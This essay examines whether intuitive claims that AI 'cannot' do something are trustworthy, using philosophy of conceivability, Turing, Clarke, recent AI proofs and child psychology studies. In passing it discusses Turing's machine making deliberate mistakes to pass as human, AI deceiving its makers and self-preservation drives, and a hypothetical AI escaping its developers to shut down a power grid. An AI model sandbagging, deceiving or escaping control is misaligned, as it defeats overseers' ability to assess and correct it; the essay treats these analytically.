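# Whether intuitive judgements that something is impossible for AI can be trusted

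## What it means to say that an AI cannot do something

People often say that artificial intelligence (AI) will never be able to do some task, such as write a great novel or make a real discovery. Some are equally confident that an AI system could never deceive the people who built it. These are impossibility judgements, in which the speaker is nearly certain that something cannot happen or be done. A few rest on a proof or on long testing. Many are intuitive, meaning that the speaker has no worked argument, calculation or test, and the idea just seems absurd.

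Such judgements are older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had no pretensions to "originate anything". A century later the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed more than a dozen things that people said no machine would ever do. These judgements matter because people act on them. An employer who is sure that AI cannot do a job makes no plans for AI doing it, and a laboratory that is sure its system cannot fail in some way has little reason to test for that failure. The opposite error is to assume that engineers will eventually build anything people can imagine.

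How far to trust a judgement of this sort depends first on what it claims, and the word "cannot" covers several different claims.

### Six readings of one sentence

Take the sentence "AI cannot prove new theorems". A speaker might mean any of the following.

| What the speaker might mean | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The idea contradicts itself, as "married bachelor" does | A consistent description of a machine that does it |
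| The laws of physics forbid it | A design whose demands for energy, memory and time fit those laws |
| No machine of any kind could do it | One machine that does it |
| One method cannot do it, such as a language model (a neural network trained to predict text) working without tools | One new theorem from that method, with no other help |
| One present model cannot do it | A success by that model, within stated limits of computing and assistance |
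| No AI will do it before a given date | A success before the date |

If one AI system proved a new theorem, that would refute the claims about logic, physics and machines in general, because nothing that happens breaks a law of logic or physics. The claims about a method, a model or a date are narrower, and only a success by that method or model, or by that date, can refute them.

In May 2026, an internal model at the AI company OpenAI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Let $u(n)$ be the largest possible number of such pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives at least $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $c>0$, and this exponent falls towards 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that $u(n)=n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ stands for a quantity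 that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The model produced a counterexample, and Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked and simplified the argument in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They show that, for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ unit distances. Their worked example gives an $\varepsilon$ of only about $6\times10^{-38}$, but this is enough to disprove the conjecture because it does not shrink as $n$ grows.

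The construction starts with a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. The lattice is built from a number field (the rational numbers enlarged by the roots of some polynomial), and each point has $f$ complex coordinates. The next step is to find lattice elements whose coordinates all have absolute value 1. If any lattice point is shifted by such an element and only one coordinate is kept, the old and new points lie exactly one unit apart in the plane. Erdős's grid is the case of one small field. The AI argument uses a sequence of fields whose size grows without limit, chosen so that the lattice never becomes too sparse. The number of points and the number of unit distances then both grow exponentially in $f$, but the number of distances grows faster. Much of the machinery was already in the literature, though Alon and colleagues say that perhaps most experts had believed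 the conjecture. They also report that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people afterwards worked on the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

So the three broadest claims are false, provided that "prove" and "new" have their ordinary meanings. Someone defending the claims can always define one of those words more narrowly. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a fifty-year-old problem about networks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom called it a very nice proof, but traced its core ideas to a 1983 paper and doubted that the model had arrived at them by itself. If a theorem counts as new only when its methods owe nothing to earlier work, this one is not new, but neither are most human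 theorems. Turing replied in the same way to the charge that machines never do anything really new, asking who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed planted by his teachers.

"Prove" is just as ambiguous. Mathematicians now often check AI proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. OpenAI released a solution, with a Lean version, to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven "Millennium" problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not correspond to the written paper, although Hansen thought the code did contain a solution. In November 2026 five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense.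 They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but they said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language. Anyone who defines a proof as a derivation that a machine can check will say that AI systems prove theorems. The case for doubt is better if a proof must give people understanding, but doubters should state that requirement before the result comes in.

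The claim about one method is harder to test because doing so requires a record of everything that went into the result. *Stellar Colosseum* is a program that runs many AI agents on one research problem. After the OpenAI result, it worked on Erdős's problem using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the program arrived at the central architecture of the OpenAI solution over 15 rounds, with partial results, objections and failed attempts carried forward each time. That is some evidence that the feat is not limited to one company's model. It does not test whether Gemini 3.1 Pro could have done it from a single prompt, without the program. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra also relied on many agents, using 64 subagents in parallel.

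Human help also makes it harder to say what an AI cannot do. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. He released the proof in November 2026, and members of the Lean community certified it within a day. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. This shows that AI can contribute to such a proof, but not that it could have found one alone.

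*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a precise form of the claim that a particular present model cannot do something. It uses $P_\theta(q)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ solves task $q$ within a fixed computing budget. If that probability is below a bound $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the task is impossible for the model in a statistical sense. If it reaches some higher threshold $\delta$, the model has the capability. Between these thresholds, the model sometimes succeeds but often fails. Saying that a model cannot do a task therefore means little unless the speaker states the budget, and a bigger budget or more training can move a task from one category to another.

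Claims with a date attached are the easiest to score. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Terence Tao, one of the most eminent living mathematicians, had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, 24 years later than it did. The same article says that superforecasters, people selected for an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That forecast was not a judgement of impossibility, and the proof does not show that it was a bad one, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Assessing the forecasters' accuracy would require a long run of such forecasts.

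### One success against many failures

In its broad form, "AI cannot do this" is a claim about every AI system, under all conditions, for all time. A single case of an AI doing it, called an existence proof, is enough to refute the claim.

The Jacobian conjecture, dating from 1939, held that a certain class of functions can always be run in reverse. In 2026 Alpöge disproved it by posting a single formula, found with an Anthropic model, for which this fails. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* reports that the result did not change the mathematician Andrew Blumberg's mind about what AI can do. He said it was exactly what he would have expected, because checking huge numbers of polynomials is hard for people and easy for machines. An existence proof refutes the claim it contradicts, but it may give us very little evidence about the next claim.

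A failure does not show that a task is impossible in the way that a success shows it is possible. A model may miss a test question because its output varies from run to run, because the wording was ambiguous, or because the scoring software misread the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats one failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and looks for a stable pattern across many similar items. Even a stable pattern can mislead. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand independent attempts. The chance that it fails a hundred times in a row is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%, so a tester who stops after a hundred attempts will usually conclude, wrongly, that the model cannot do it. However many attempts the tester makes, the results apply only to the system tested and the help it had. Repeated failures sometimes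 give good reason to think success is less likely, but they cannot prove that no system could succeed.

### "Could not" and "would never"

The claim that a system *could not* do something is about its abilities, while the claim that it *would never* do it is about its dispositions, meaning how it behaves when it has both the ability and the occasion. Turing gave an example of a machine that could do something but would not. Critics had told him that an interrogator could always unmask a machine by setting it sums, because its answers would be too accurate. Turing replied that a machine built to pass as human would make mistakes on purpose, so an examiner who saw only the answers would think it was bad at arithmetic.

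People often confuse the claim that an AI cannot do something with the claim that it will not. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy (2021) groups under technical objections to the idea that AI is dangerous both "AI Can't Generate Novel Plans" and the view that a drive for self-preservation appears only if someone programs it in. One good, novel plan from an AI system would refute the first. The second could be true even of a system that plans superbly, and testing it means giving the system the means and opportunity to protect itself and watching what it does. A clean record proves little if the system lacked the ability to do otherwise. For example, a program too weak to deceive anyone will look honest, but its record doesn't show how a stronger successor would behave.

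Impossibility judgements can also be about either capabilities or failure modes. A capability is a task that a system can carry out under stated conditions, and a failure mode is a way it can behave that its makers did not want. Turing's list of things that machines supposedly cannot do includes making mistakes, which is a failure mode. He thought the critics had confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning comes from a mechanical or electrical fault, and an abstract machine, which exists only in mathematics, is free of such faults by definition. An error of conclusion is a false output, and a machine in perfect working order can produce one, for example by generalising from past cases and getting the next one wrong. "Machines never make mistakes" is thus true only of errors of functioning in abstract machines. Someone who applies it to a real system is ruling out a failure mode because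 of a definition that does not cover that system.

### Turing on the machines people have seen

Under "arguments from various disabilities", Turing grouped the objections of critics who granted that machines could do everything mentioned so far but insisted that they would never do X. Their examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and learning from experience. "No support is usually offered for these statements," he observed. He guessed that people generalise from the thousands of machines they see in a lifetime. Those machines are ugly, and each serves one narrow purpose and is useless for a slightly different one, so people conclude, mostly without noticing, that machines have to be like that.

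Judging what machines can do from the machines one has seen is a respectable way to reason. Turing compared it to a burnt child fearing the fire. It gives the right answer for familiar kinds of machine, because the next typewriter off the line has the same parts as the last one and so the same limits. But it can fail for a new kind of machine. Turing thought many of the limits people had noticed came from the very small storage of the machines they knew; until recently, a capacity of even a thousand digits had been rare. Thousands of observations of those machines don't show that a machine without that constraint would have the same limits. He compared the mistake to that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French, because all their evidence, though plentiful, comes from one place.

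The induction can therefore support a claim about present models far better than a claim about all machines. Extending it to all machines requires a reason to think that whatever causes the limit will persist. But showing that someone has a poor reason for saying "never" does not show that the thing can be done, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

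People easily mistake a current limit for a permanent one, as the case of Babbage's Analytical Engine shows. Babbage could not finish it because the workshops of his time could not cut parts precisely enough. A dozen years after his death, his biographer wrote that the engine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility for ever. By the time Arthur C. Clarke told this story in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), thousands of computers were running on Babbage's principles.

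### Clarke's two kinds of failure

Clarke, a science-fiction writer who had also promoted space flight for decades, collected confident claims that something was impossible and grouped them by the mistake behind each.

In a *failure of nerve*, the critic has all the relevant facts but does not accept what follows from them. Clarke's best-known example is the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who argued at the start of the twentieth century that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force" could carry a man long distances through the air. Newcomb allowed that a wholly new discovery, such as a way to neutralise gravity, might change this, but he was wrong about what existing means could do. The basic facts of aeronautics were in print, and the Wright brothers were fitting a petrol engine to wings at about the time his essay was circulating. Clarke attributed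 this failure to a lack of courage. Turing gave a less moral explanation for errors of the same general type. He thought people assume that once they know a fact they also know everything that follows from it, and forget that working out the consequences takes work.

In a *failure of imagination*, the critic reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that astronomers could measure the forms, distances and motions of the heavenly bodies but could never learn their chemical make-up. The spectroscope later let astronomers work out a star's composition from its light. Clarke does not blame Comte for failing to foresee the instrument, since nobody could have, but Comte is fairly held responsible for claiming that astronomers could never learn what the stars are made of.

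The two errors have different remedies. Newcomb could have corrected his by working more carefully with the evidence available. Comte lacked the spectroscope, which more careful work would not have given him, so the most he could have done was claim less. When a critic denies that AI can do something, it is often hard to tell at the time which error the critic risks making, because a critic who lacks a decisive fact does not know that it is missing.

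Clarke drew what people now call his first law from such cases. It says that an eminent, elderly scientist is nearly always right to call a thing possible and "very probably wrong" to call it impossible. The law is useful as a warning but worth little as a statistic, because Clarke looked for denials that had failed and did not count the ones that held. He himself mentions perpetual motion as a wild dream, and the scientists who ruled it out have not been proved wrong.

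He could also make the opposite error. His chapter on failures of nerve ends with the claim that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough, whatever the technical difficulties, but nothing in his examples supports a rule that broad. He wrote in the book's introduction that his concern was "with what, not with when", but in an article that Caltech published around 1970 he predicted that the arrival of ultra-intelligent machines would "probably happen by the year 2001".

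## Whether being unable to conceive of something shows it is impossible

Comte saw no way to get hold of a piece of a star, and he concluded that nobody would ever learn a star's chemistry. Many confident claims about AI rest on similar reasoning. Set out in full, it goes:

1. I cannot conceive of X.
2. Whatever is inconceivable is impossible.
3. So X is impossible.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "conceive" means the same thing in each. But people who argue this way often use one meaning when they report what they cannot conceive, and need another for the impossibility to follow.

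### Drawing a blank

In 1993 the philosopher Stephen Yablo distinguished two things people can mean by "I cannot conceive of X". Someone *finds X inconceivable* if every situation she can imagine seems to rule X out. She *merely fails to conceive of X* if she cannot imagine a situation in which X is clearly true, but the situations she does imagine leave open whether X is true.

Failing to imagine something is stronger evidence that it is impossible when we can see why every attempt must fail. We cannot imagine a triangle with one side as long as the other two combined, because the two shorter sides would have to lie flat along the longest, leaving only a line. A mathematician who tried, before May 2026, to imagine a set of points with far more unit distances than Erdős's grid would probably also have failed. But she would have learned only about the arrangements she tried, and an OpenAI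 model later found others that beat the grid.

Most claims that begin "I can't see how an AI could..." resemble the mathematician's failure. Suppose a woman says that no AI could write a great novel. She can imagine good critics praising a novel and then learning that a program wrote it. She may find the scene far-fetched, but it contains no contradiction. She just can't imagine how the program came to write the book. The scene doesn't show that a program could write a great novel, since the critics might have been misinformed about the author, but it gives her no basis for saying "never" either. Her failure to think of a way it could happen may still be evidence that it is unlikely, depending on how thoroughly she searched.

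Some supposed feats of AI are inconceivable in Yablo's sense. No program could win every game of chess it plays, including games against an exact copy of itself, because in any such game at least one copy fails to win. This judgement deserves near-certainty, but it now rests on a contradiction the speaker can point to, not on anyone's ability to imagine. So it is worth asking people who call something inconceivable what goes wrong when they try to imagine it, because if they can answer, others can check their argument.

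People also say "inconceivable" when they mean "unbelievable". The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill noticed this in the old dispute over the antipodes, the people living on the opposite side of the Earth. Early thinkers could easily picture such people but could not believe they would stay there, because it seemed obvious that they would fall off. Herbert Spencer, who defended inconceivability as a test of truth, made the same distinction. He thought it unbelievable, but not inconceivable, that a cannonball fired from England would reach America.

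For decades, films have shown AI systems deceiving their makers, so someone who calls such deception inconceivable can almost certainly picture it and means that he does not believe it will happen. He needs evidence about AI systems to support that belief, and what he can or cannot imagine is not such evidence.

### Mill against Whewell and Spencer

According to Mill, X may be possible even when everything a person imagines seems to rule it out. In his treatise on logic, he argued that what people can conceive depends largely on what they have experienced. If a person always encounters two things together, she finds it harder and harder to think of them apart, and may eventually be unable to. She will then feel that nothing could separate them, but only because she is used to thinking of them together.

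One of Mill's examples is gravity. The followers of Descartes rejected Newton's theory because they thought it absurd that a body could act where it is not, as the sun seems to do when it pulls on the Earth. They preferred to believe, without evidence, that invisible whirlpools of matter carried the planets round. Newton himself thought that some medium must carry the force. Later generations grew up with the theory and found it easy to conceive.

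This example is less clear-cut than Mill supposed, because in Einstein's theory gravity does not act instantly across empty space. So Descartes's followers were right to be suspicious of one feature of Newton's account, but wrong to reject universal gravitation. They could not tell from the feeling of absurdity which part of the theory to doubt.

Mill's account also explains the habit Turing described of judging all machines by the ones we have seen. A person who has only known books written by humans will find it hard to conceive of a good book without a human author. That difficulty would arise whether or not a machine could write one, so it is not evidence either way. Psychologists have since studied the effect of familiarity in experiments on possibility judgements.

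Mill was attacking William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher and historian of science, who thought science could arrive at necessary truths, or truths that had to be so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell*, he held that these truths follow from the meanings of our basic ideas. Anyone who clearly understands "seven", "eight" and "addition" sees that seven and eight must make 15. Other ideas take centuries of scientific work to become clear. Physicists needed experiments to discover that a moving body keeps moving unless a force acts on it, but Whewell thought they could see that the law had to hold once they had a clear idea of force.

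This gave Whewell an answer to stories like that of the antipodes. In his view, a truth is necessary if someone with clear ideas cannot distinctly conceive its opposite. People with confused ideas may find true things inconceivable, or may think they can conceive of things that make no sense. A beginner in geometry, for instance, may see nothing wrong with two straight lines enclosing a space.

Mill replied that his own theory explained the same history better. People found the law of motion very hard to believe, but after long practice they could no longer think of motion in any other way. Whewell had even suggested that nobody could conceive of a world in which chemical elements combined in arbitrary proportions. The chemist who discovered that they combine in fixed proportions was still alive, and Mill thought it astonishing that such a recent discovery could already seem inevitable. Whewell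 later explained that he had meant only that future chemists might come to see the law as necessary.

Two difficulties remain for Whewell. First, he needed a reason to expect that what follows from our ideas will also be true of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reason was that God made the world according to certain ideas and gave human minds the beginnings of the same ideas. Anyone who does without this theology needs another reason. Second, Whewell's test works only for people whose ideas are already clear, and someone with a confused idea of intelligence or creativity may feel just as sure as someone with a clear one.

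Spencer's defence was closer to Mill's own outlook. He agreed that all knowledge comes from experience, and argued that this was why inconceivability mattered. If people cannot conceive of a thing, it conflicts with everything they have experienced so far, and they have no better evidence available. He admitted that people sometimes make mistakes, but a boy who says every time he adds up a column of figures that 35 and 9 make 46 does not discredit arithmetic. Spencer added that every proof must stop somewhere, and that when we accept a step without further proof, we do so because we cannot conceive of its being false.

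Mill asked why anyone should consult inconceivability as a summary of experience when the experience itself is available. If all past observations favour a belief, its defenders should say so, and then others can ask how much those observations are worth. Every metal anyone had tested sank in water until Humphry Davy isolated potassium, which floats, and every swan known to Europeans was white until they reached Australia. Mill also denied that inconceivability faithfully sums up experience. Descartes's followers had all their lives seen things fall without anything visibly pushing them, yet they could not conceive of motion without contact.

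Spencer was right that reasoning has to rely somewhere on simply seeing that a step holds. That is reasonable for a step as short as adding 35 and 9, which a person can take in at once and check in several ways. Nobody can take in at once all the programs that people might write, so the reliability of arithmetic doesn't support the claim that none of them could write a great novel. If the claim is meant to sum up experience with AI, the speaker should follow Mill's advice and say which systems people tried, when, and what happened.

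### What better reasoning might change

In 2002, David Chalmers distinguished between senses of the vague word "conceivable". He mainly wanted to know whether conceivable things are possible, but his distinctions also help with the argument from inconceivability. Something is conceivable *at first glance* ("prima facie") if a person considers it and finds that it passes the relevant test, such as containing no contradiction she can detect. It is *ideally* conceivable if no better reasoning would overturn that verdict.

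Chalmers avoided defining ideal conceivability by what a perfect reasoner would think, because there might be a better reasoner than any possible one we pick, and so no perfect one. He also ruled out defining "better reasoning" as reasoning that gets closer to the truth about what is possible, because that would make the link between conceivability and possibility true by definition and therefore useless.

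Unsolved problems in mathematics show how much conceivability at first glance can differ from ideal conceivability. Before Erdős's conjecture was disproved, mathematicians could find no contradiction in it or in its denial, so both were conceivable at first glance. Only the denial was ideally conceivable, because reasoning alone could rule the conjecture out.

Judgements of inconceivability need the same care. The table sets out three things that a speaker might mean by "I cannot conceive of X".

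| What the speaker means | Can she tell that this is so? | Does it follow that X is impossible? |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't think how X could come about" | Usually | No |
| "Everything I imagine seems to rule X out" | Often, though she may not have tried very hard | No, but it is a reason to look for a contradiction |
| "No reasoning, however good, could make sense of X" | Only if she has a proof or something close to one | Yes, or very nearly |

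The argument that X is impossible because it is inconceivable is persuasive only while it is unclear what the speaker means by "inconceivable". She may mean that she cannot think how X could come about, which is probably true but shows little about whether X is possible. If she means instead that no reasoning could make sense of X, then X would be impossible, but she cannot establish this by trying to imagine X.

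The philosopher Daniel Dennett accused other philosophers of often mistaking the limits of their imagination for a discovery about what must be the case. The accusation is fair against someone who gave up early, but it does not settle whether the thing they failed to imagine is possible. A person may be unable to imagine something because it is impossible, such as a triangle with one side as long as the other two combined. To show that a philosopher has made Dennett's mistake, a critic has to describe the situation the philosopher overlooked or find a flaw in the reason given for ruling it out.

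### Leibniz's mill

The hardest cases concern minds, where many people feel sure that something is impossible even after long and careful thought. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked his readers to imagine a machine whose structure lets it think, feel and perceive, and then to imagine it enlarged in proportion until they could walk into it as they would into a mill. Inside, he argued, they would find parts pushing against one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, one without parts, and could never belong to a machine.

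It seems impossible to the visitor that any amount of pushing could add up to seeing red. But he just cannot see how the moving parts would produce perception. They do not rule it out in the way that the flattened triangle rules itself out. He might be equally puzzled inside an enlarged pocket calculator, where he would find switches opening and closing but no part that looked like multiplication. The calculator still multiplies, because all that switching amounts to multiplying.

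A defender of Leibniz can reply that the calculator is a poor comparison. A visitor who learned how its switches stand for numbers could work out that it multiplies, but a visitor to the mill might learn everything about the parts and still wonder whether it perceived anything. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument from being unable to imagine how the parts produce perception to being able to imagine all the parts working without it. The defender now also claims that he could still imagine this after the best possible reasoning.

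The mill argument also poses a problem for many people who would use it against AI, because it applies equally to the human brain. If we enlarged a brain in the same way, a visitor would see cells passing chemicals and electrical signals to one another, but no perception. Leibniz could accept this because he did not think that perception belonged to the brain. Someone who thinks that brains perceive and machines cannot needs a further reason, perhaps something about living cells.

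A more elaborate example suggests that the feeling of impossibility depends heavily on unfamiliarity. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel describes imaginary sea creatures called "supersquids", whose brains lie mostly in their thousand tentacles. The parts of the brain communicate by light signals, so a supersquid can detach its limbs and send them across the sea while still thinking as one creature. Some supersquids are philosophers and psychologists, and one has learned English well enough to discuss consciousness like any other speaker. People tend to resist the idea of a mind in scattered pieces, a resistance that Schwitzgebel considers a prejudice and calls "contiguism". He argues that anyone who thinks consciousness arises from the organisation of matter should accept that supersquids are conscious.

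Schwitzgebel then uses the same reasoning to argue that, if consciousness does arise that way, the United States is probably conscious too. Many readers will take that as a reason to reject an earlier step. He answers that every serious theory of consciousness has some implication that is bizarre by common-sense standards. If he is right, strangeness alone cannot rule out a theory, because it would rule out all of them.

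Even if Leibniz was right about perception, his conclusion would set no limit on what machines can do. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture whether or not anything inside it perceives. To use the mill argument to support a claim such as "AI will never write a great novel", someone would have to show that writing a great novel requires the kind of perception Leibniz meant.

### Zombies, Mary and conflicting intuitions

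The revised version of Leibniz's argument resembles a modern one about "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to conscious people but without experience. *A Conceivability Argument* describes physicalism as roughly the view that a complete description of the world in terms of fundamental physics leaves nothing out. Physicalism therefore rules out a world physically identical to ours but without pain. Chalmers argues that such a world is conceivable and therefore possible, so physicalism is false. Like Leibniz's argument, this one draws a conclusion about what is possible from what people can conceive, but it assumes that conceivable things are possible rather than that inconceivable things are impossible.

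The psychologist Iris Berent has tested how steady these intuitions are. In her experiments, described in Northeastern University's *Our brains trick us into thinking consciousness can reside outside the body*, people imagined a zombie twin of themselves. They described a creature with their physical features but not their thoughts and feelings, which suggests that they see the mind as separate from the body.

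Participants also considered the philosopher Frank Jackson's character Mary, a scientist who knows everything about colour and how the brain perceives it but has lived in a black-and-white world. When she sees a red rose for the first time, people say she learns something she could not have learned from physical science. Berent then asked whether seeing the rose would transform Mary and whether the experience would show up in a scan of her brain, and people answered yes to both. Berent concludes that they treat consciousness as non-physical when they think about zombies and as physical when they think about Mary's brain. Since consciousness cannot have changed between the questions, she attributes the shift to human psychology.

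The two sets of answers do not strictly contradict each other. A dualist, who believes that mind and matter are distinct, can say that Mary's experience is non-physical and that it also causes, or accompanies, activity in her brain. The scan question therefore does not show that people think the experience *is* brain activity. The university's article also gives no figures for how many people gave each answer. Berent's case is stronger as a warning about method. If an intuition about consciousness changes with the story that prompts it, one story is not enough to support a confident conclusion. Northeastern University also reports her earlier finding that autistic people are less inclined to dualism than neurotypical people, so the strength of the intuition also varies between people.

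None of this shows that dualism is false, or that an AI system could be conscious. An intuition with a psychological explanation may still be correct, but it is not strong evidence until someone gives a reason to think that the intuition would be different if the facts were different.

### From "I can imagine it" to "it is possible"

Inferring that something is possible because people can imagine it is risky, partly because, as Chalmers warned, they may have imagined only evidence for it. Someone who tries to imagine that a true mathematical claim is false may picture experts announcing that it is false, but the experts could be mistaken. People make the same mistake about AI when they imagine a newspaper headline reporting an event and suppose that they have imagined the event itself.

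Peter van Inwagen made a similar point in 1998 with the example of transparent iron. Someone who pictures a clear pane and supposes that it is iron has a picture that would fit a pane of glass equally well. Whether iron could be transparent depends on how its atoms and electrons respond to light, and van Inwagen thought that properly imagining transparent iron requires the kind of detail that a physicist would need to explain it. He argued that a casual mental picture gives us no reason to think transparent iron possible, though he did not claim that it is impossible. He took the same view of many of the strange scenarios that philosophers rely on.

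Critics have called this standard too strict. *Moderate Modal Skepticism* prefers Yablo's account of how conceivability supports possibility, and argues that on this account van Inwagen's sceptical conclusion does not follow. The thought experiments it defends include zombies and Mary. It does seem wrong to demand every detail, since we can imagine a tiger in the garden without deciding how many stripes it has, and no number of stripes would stop it being there. But when we imagine transparent iron, the details we leave out might be what makes it impossible. The amount of detail required should therefore depend on whether the missing details could make the thing impossible.

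This standard applies equally to predictions of wonderful and terrible outcomes from AI. Suppose someone imagines an AI system curing Alzheimer's disease within a week, and pictures only grateful patients. He has left out how the system learns what causes the disease, and how anyone could confirm within a week that a treatment has stopped a decline that takes years. Someone who imagines an AI system escaping its developers and shutting down a country's electricity may likewise picture only dark cities, and leave out how the system gets access to the controls, what computers it runs on after it escapes, and why nobody stops it in time. In both cases, picturing the outcome doesn't show whether the missing steps are easy or impossible.

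It is inconsistent to demand a full mechanism from people who predict disasters while accepting predictions of cures based on a hopeful scenario, or the other way round. A critic who finds a gap in an account of how something could happen has shown only that the account doesn't establish that it is possible. If he concludes that it could never happen, he is again arguing from his own inability to see how it could.

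Being able to imagine something also doesn't show that engineers can build it. Philosophers who defend the step from conceivability to possibility usually mean a very broad kind of possibility, which includes worlds with different laws of nature. Chalmers gives the example of an object travelling faster than a billion metres per second, more than three times the speed of light. He finds this conceivable and thinks it may be possible in the broad sense, but it breaks the laws of physics. AI systems have to work under the laws we have, so even if every ideally conceivable thing were possible in the broad sense, some would remain impossible to build.

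Yablo doubted that philosophers had found any serious alternative to conceivability as a basis for claims about what is possible. *Modal epistemology made concrete* suggests that he may have exaggerated, and lists several alternatives, including knowledge of counterfactuals (what would happen if something were different) and abduction (reasoning to the best explanation).

Counterfactual reasoning about AI is often more useful than a vivid mental picture because it can start from an existing system. If a program can check one proof in an hour on one computer, then a thousand copies on a thousand similar computers could check a thousand proofs of that kind in the same hour. This conclusion depends on a known ability and one well-understood change. Concluding that the program could also *discover* a thousand important proofs would require assuming a new ability, and adding computers does not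 by itself justify that assumption.

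## How unfamiliar things come to seem impossible

Mill argued that people find a thing inconceivable mainly because they have met nothing like it, and he took his evidence from the history of science. Psychologists have since tested the idea by asking children and adults whether strange events could happen in real life. Hardly any of these experiments mention AI, but they show how people judge what is possible when they have no proof or test to rely on, as most people don't when they say what AI could never do.

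### Children who deny that anyone could own a peacock

Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey started this line of research with *Improbable or impossible?* (2007). In their first experiment, they asked 48 children and 16 adults whether a person could do various things in real life. Some were ordinary, such as eating an apple, some were improbable, such as keeping a lion as a pet or making a building in the shape of a coffee mug, and some were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall. Adults accept that improbable things can happen. The four-year-olds denied that the improbable things were possible nearly as often as they denied the impossible ones, and the six-year-olds denied them about half the time. The eight-year-olds still accepted them less often than adults did.

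Shtulman and Carey concluded that when young children can't imagine how an event could happen, they take this as evidence that it is impossible. In Yablo's terms, the children have merely failed to conceive of the event, but they answer as if they had found it inconceivable.

The children might have misunderstood the question, since "Could someone have a pet peacock?" can also mean "Is that allowed?". Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) tested this with 159 children aged four to seven in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*. They asked some of the children whether someone *could* have a pet peacock and others whether someone *has ever* had one, which isn't a question about permission. Both groups mostly said no to the improbable events.

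Some of the denials come from the choice of answers people are given. Khan and Starmans questioned 240 children and 550 adults, and let some of them answer "possible, but unlikely" instead of just "possible". People of all ages said "impossible" less often when they had that option, though many children still called unlikely events impossible. So an adult who calls something impossible may only mean that she doubts it will happen. Before arguing with someone who says that AI will never do something, it is worth asking whether they would accept "possible, but unlikely".

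Children don't call an event impossible just because its odds are low. If a bag holds ten blue marbles and one red one, they generally understand that a person who picks without looking could get the red one. *Denying the possible*, a research review by Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026), concludes that children deny that an event is possible only if it is also unusual in some other way. Children also deny that machines they have never come across, such as voice changers and motion detectors, are possible.

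### Causes and precedents

Psychologists disagree about how a child decides that something is impossible. Shtulman and Carey propose that she tries to think of circumstances that would bring the event about. If someone asks her whether a person could drink onion juice, she tries to imagine how anyone would get some, and says no if nothing comes to mind.

Failing to think of a way something could happen does not fully explain these judgements, because children who do think of a way often still say it is impossible. In one experiment that Goulding and colleagues describe, six- and seven-year-olds explained how a person might have got a peacock, for example from a pet shop, but still denied that anyone could own one. The children may have been explaining how it would happen in a story, so the result is not decisive. Telling children about causes does not help much by itself either. Hearing how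 a juicer turns apples into apple juice did not make children more likely to think cauliflower juice was possible, but an explanation that used pickle juice as its example did.

Pickle juice is a precedent because it shows that somebody has already juiced something odd. A rival explanation is that children search their memories for a similar event and say "impossible" if they find none. *A Similarity Heuristic in Children's Possibility Judgments* (Goulding and Friedman, 2021) provides evidence for this from experiments with 250 participants. Children who had heard of someone with a pet elephant often accepted that a person could have a pet zebra, while those who had heard only of a pet dog still denied it.

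In *Improbable but Possible*, Shtulman, Goulding and Friedman tried to teach children how to judge whether something is possible. They trained 69 children to look for similar events that had really happened and 59 to look for causes. Before and after the training, the children judged pets, ice creams and houses, some ordinary, some odd and some impossible. Both kinds of training led them to accept more of the odd ones as possible, but only for the types of event they had practised on. Shtulman and colleagues infer that children can see why precedents and causes matter when an adult supplies them, but do not look for them on their own.

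Adults may use the same method, with more memories to draw on. Goulding and colleagues point out that people usually agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200. Few could name anything in human biology that would rule out 200, but they know of people who have lived a little past 100 and of nobody who has come close to 200.

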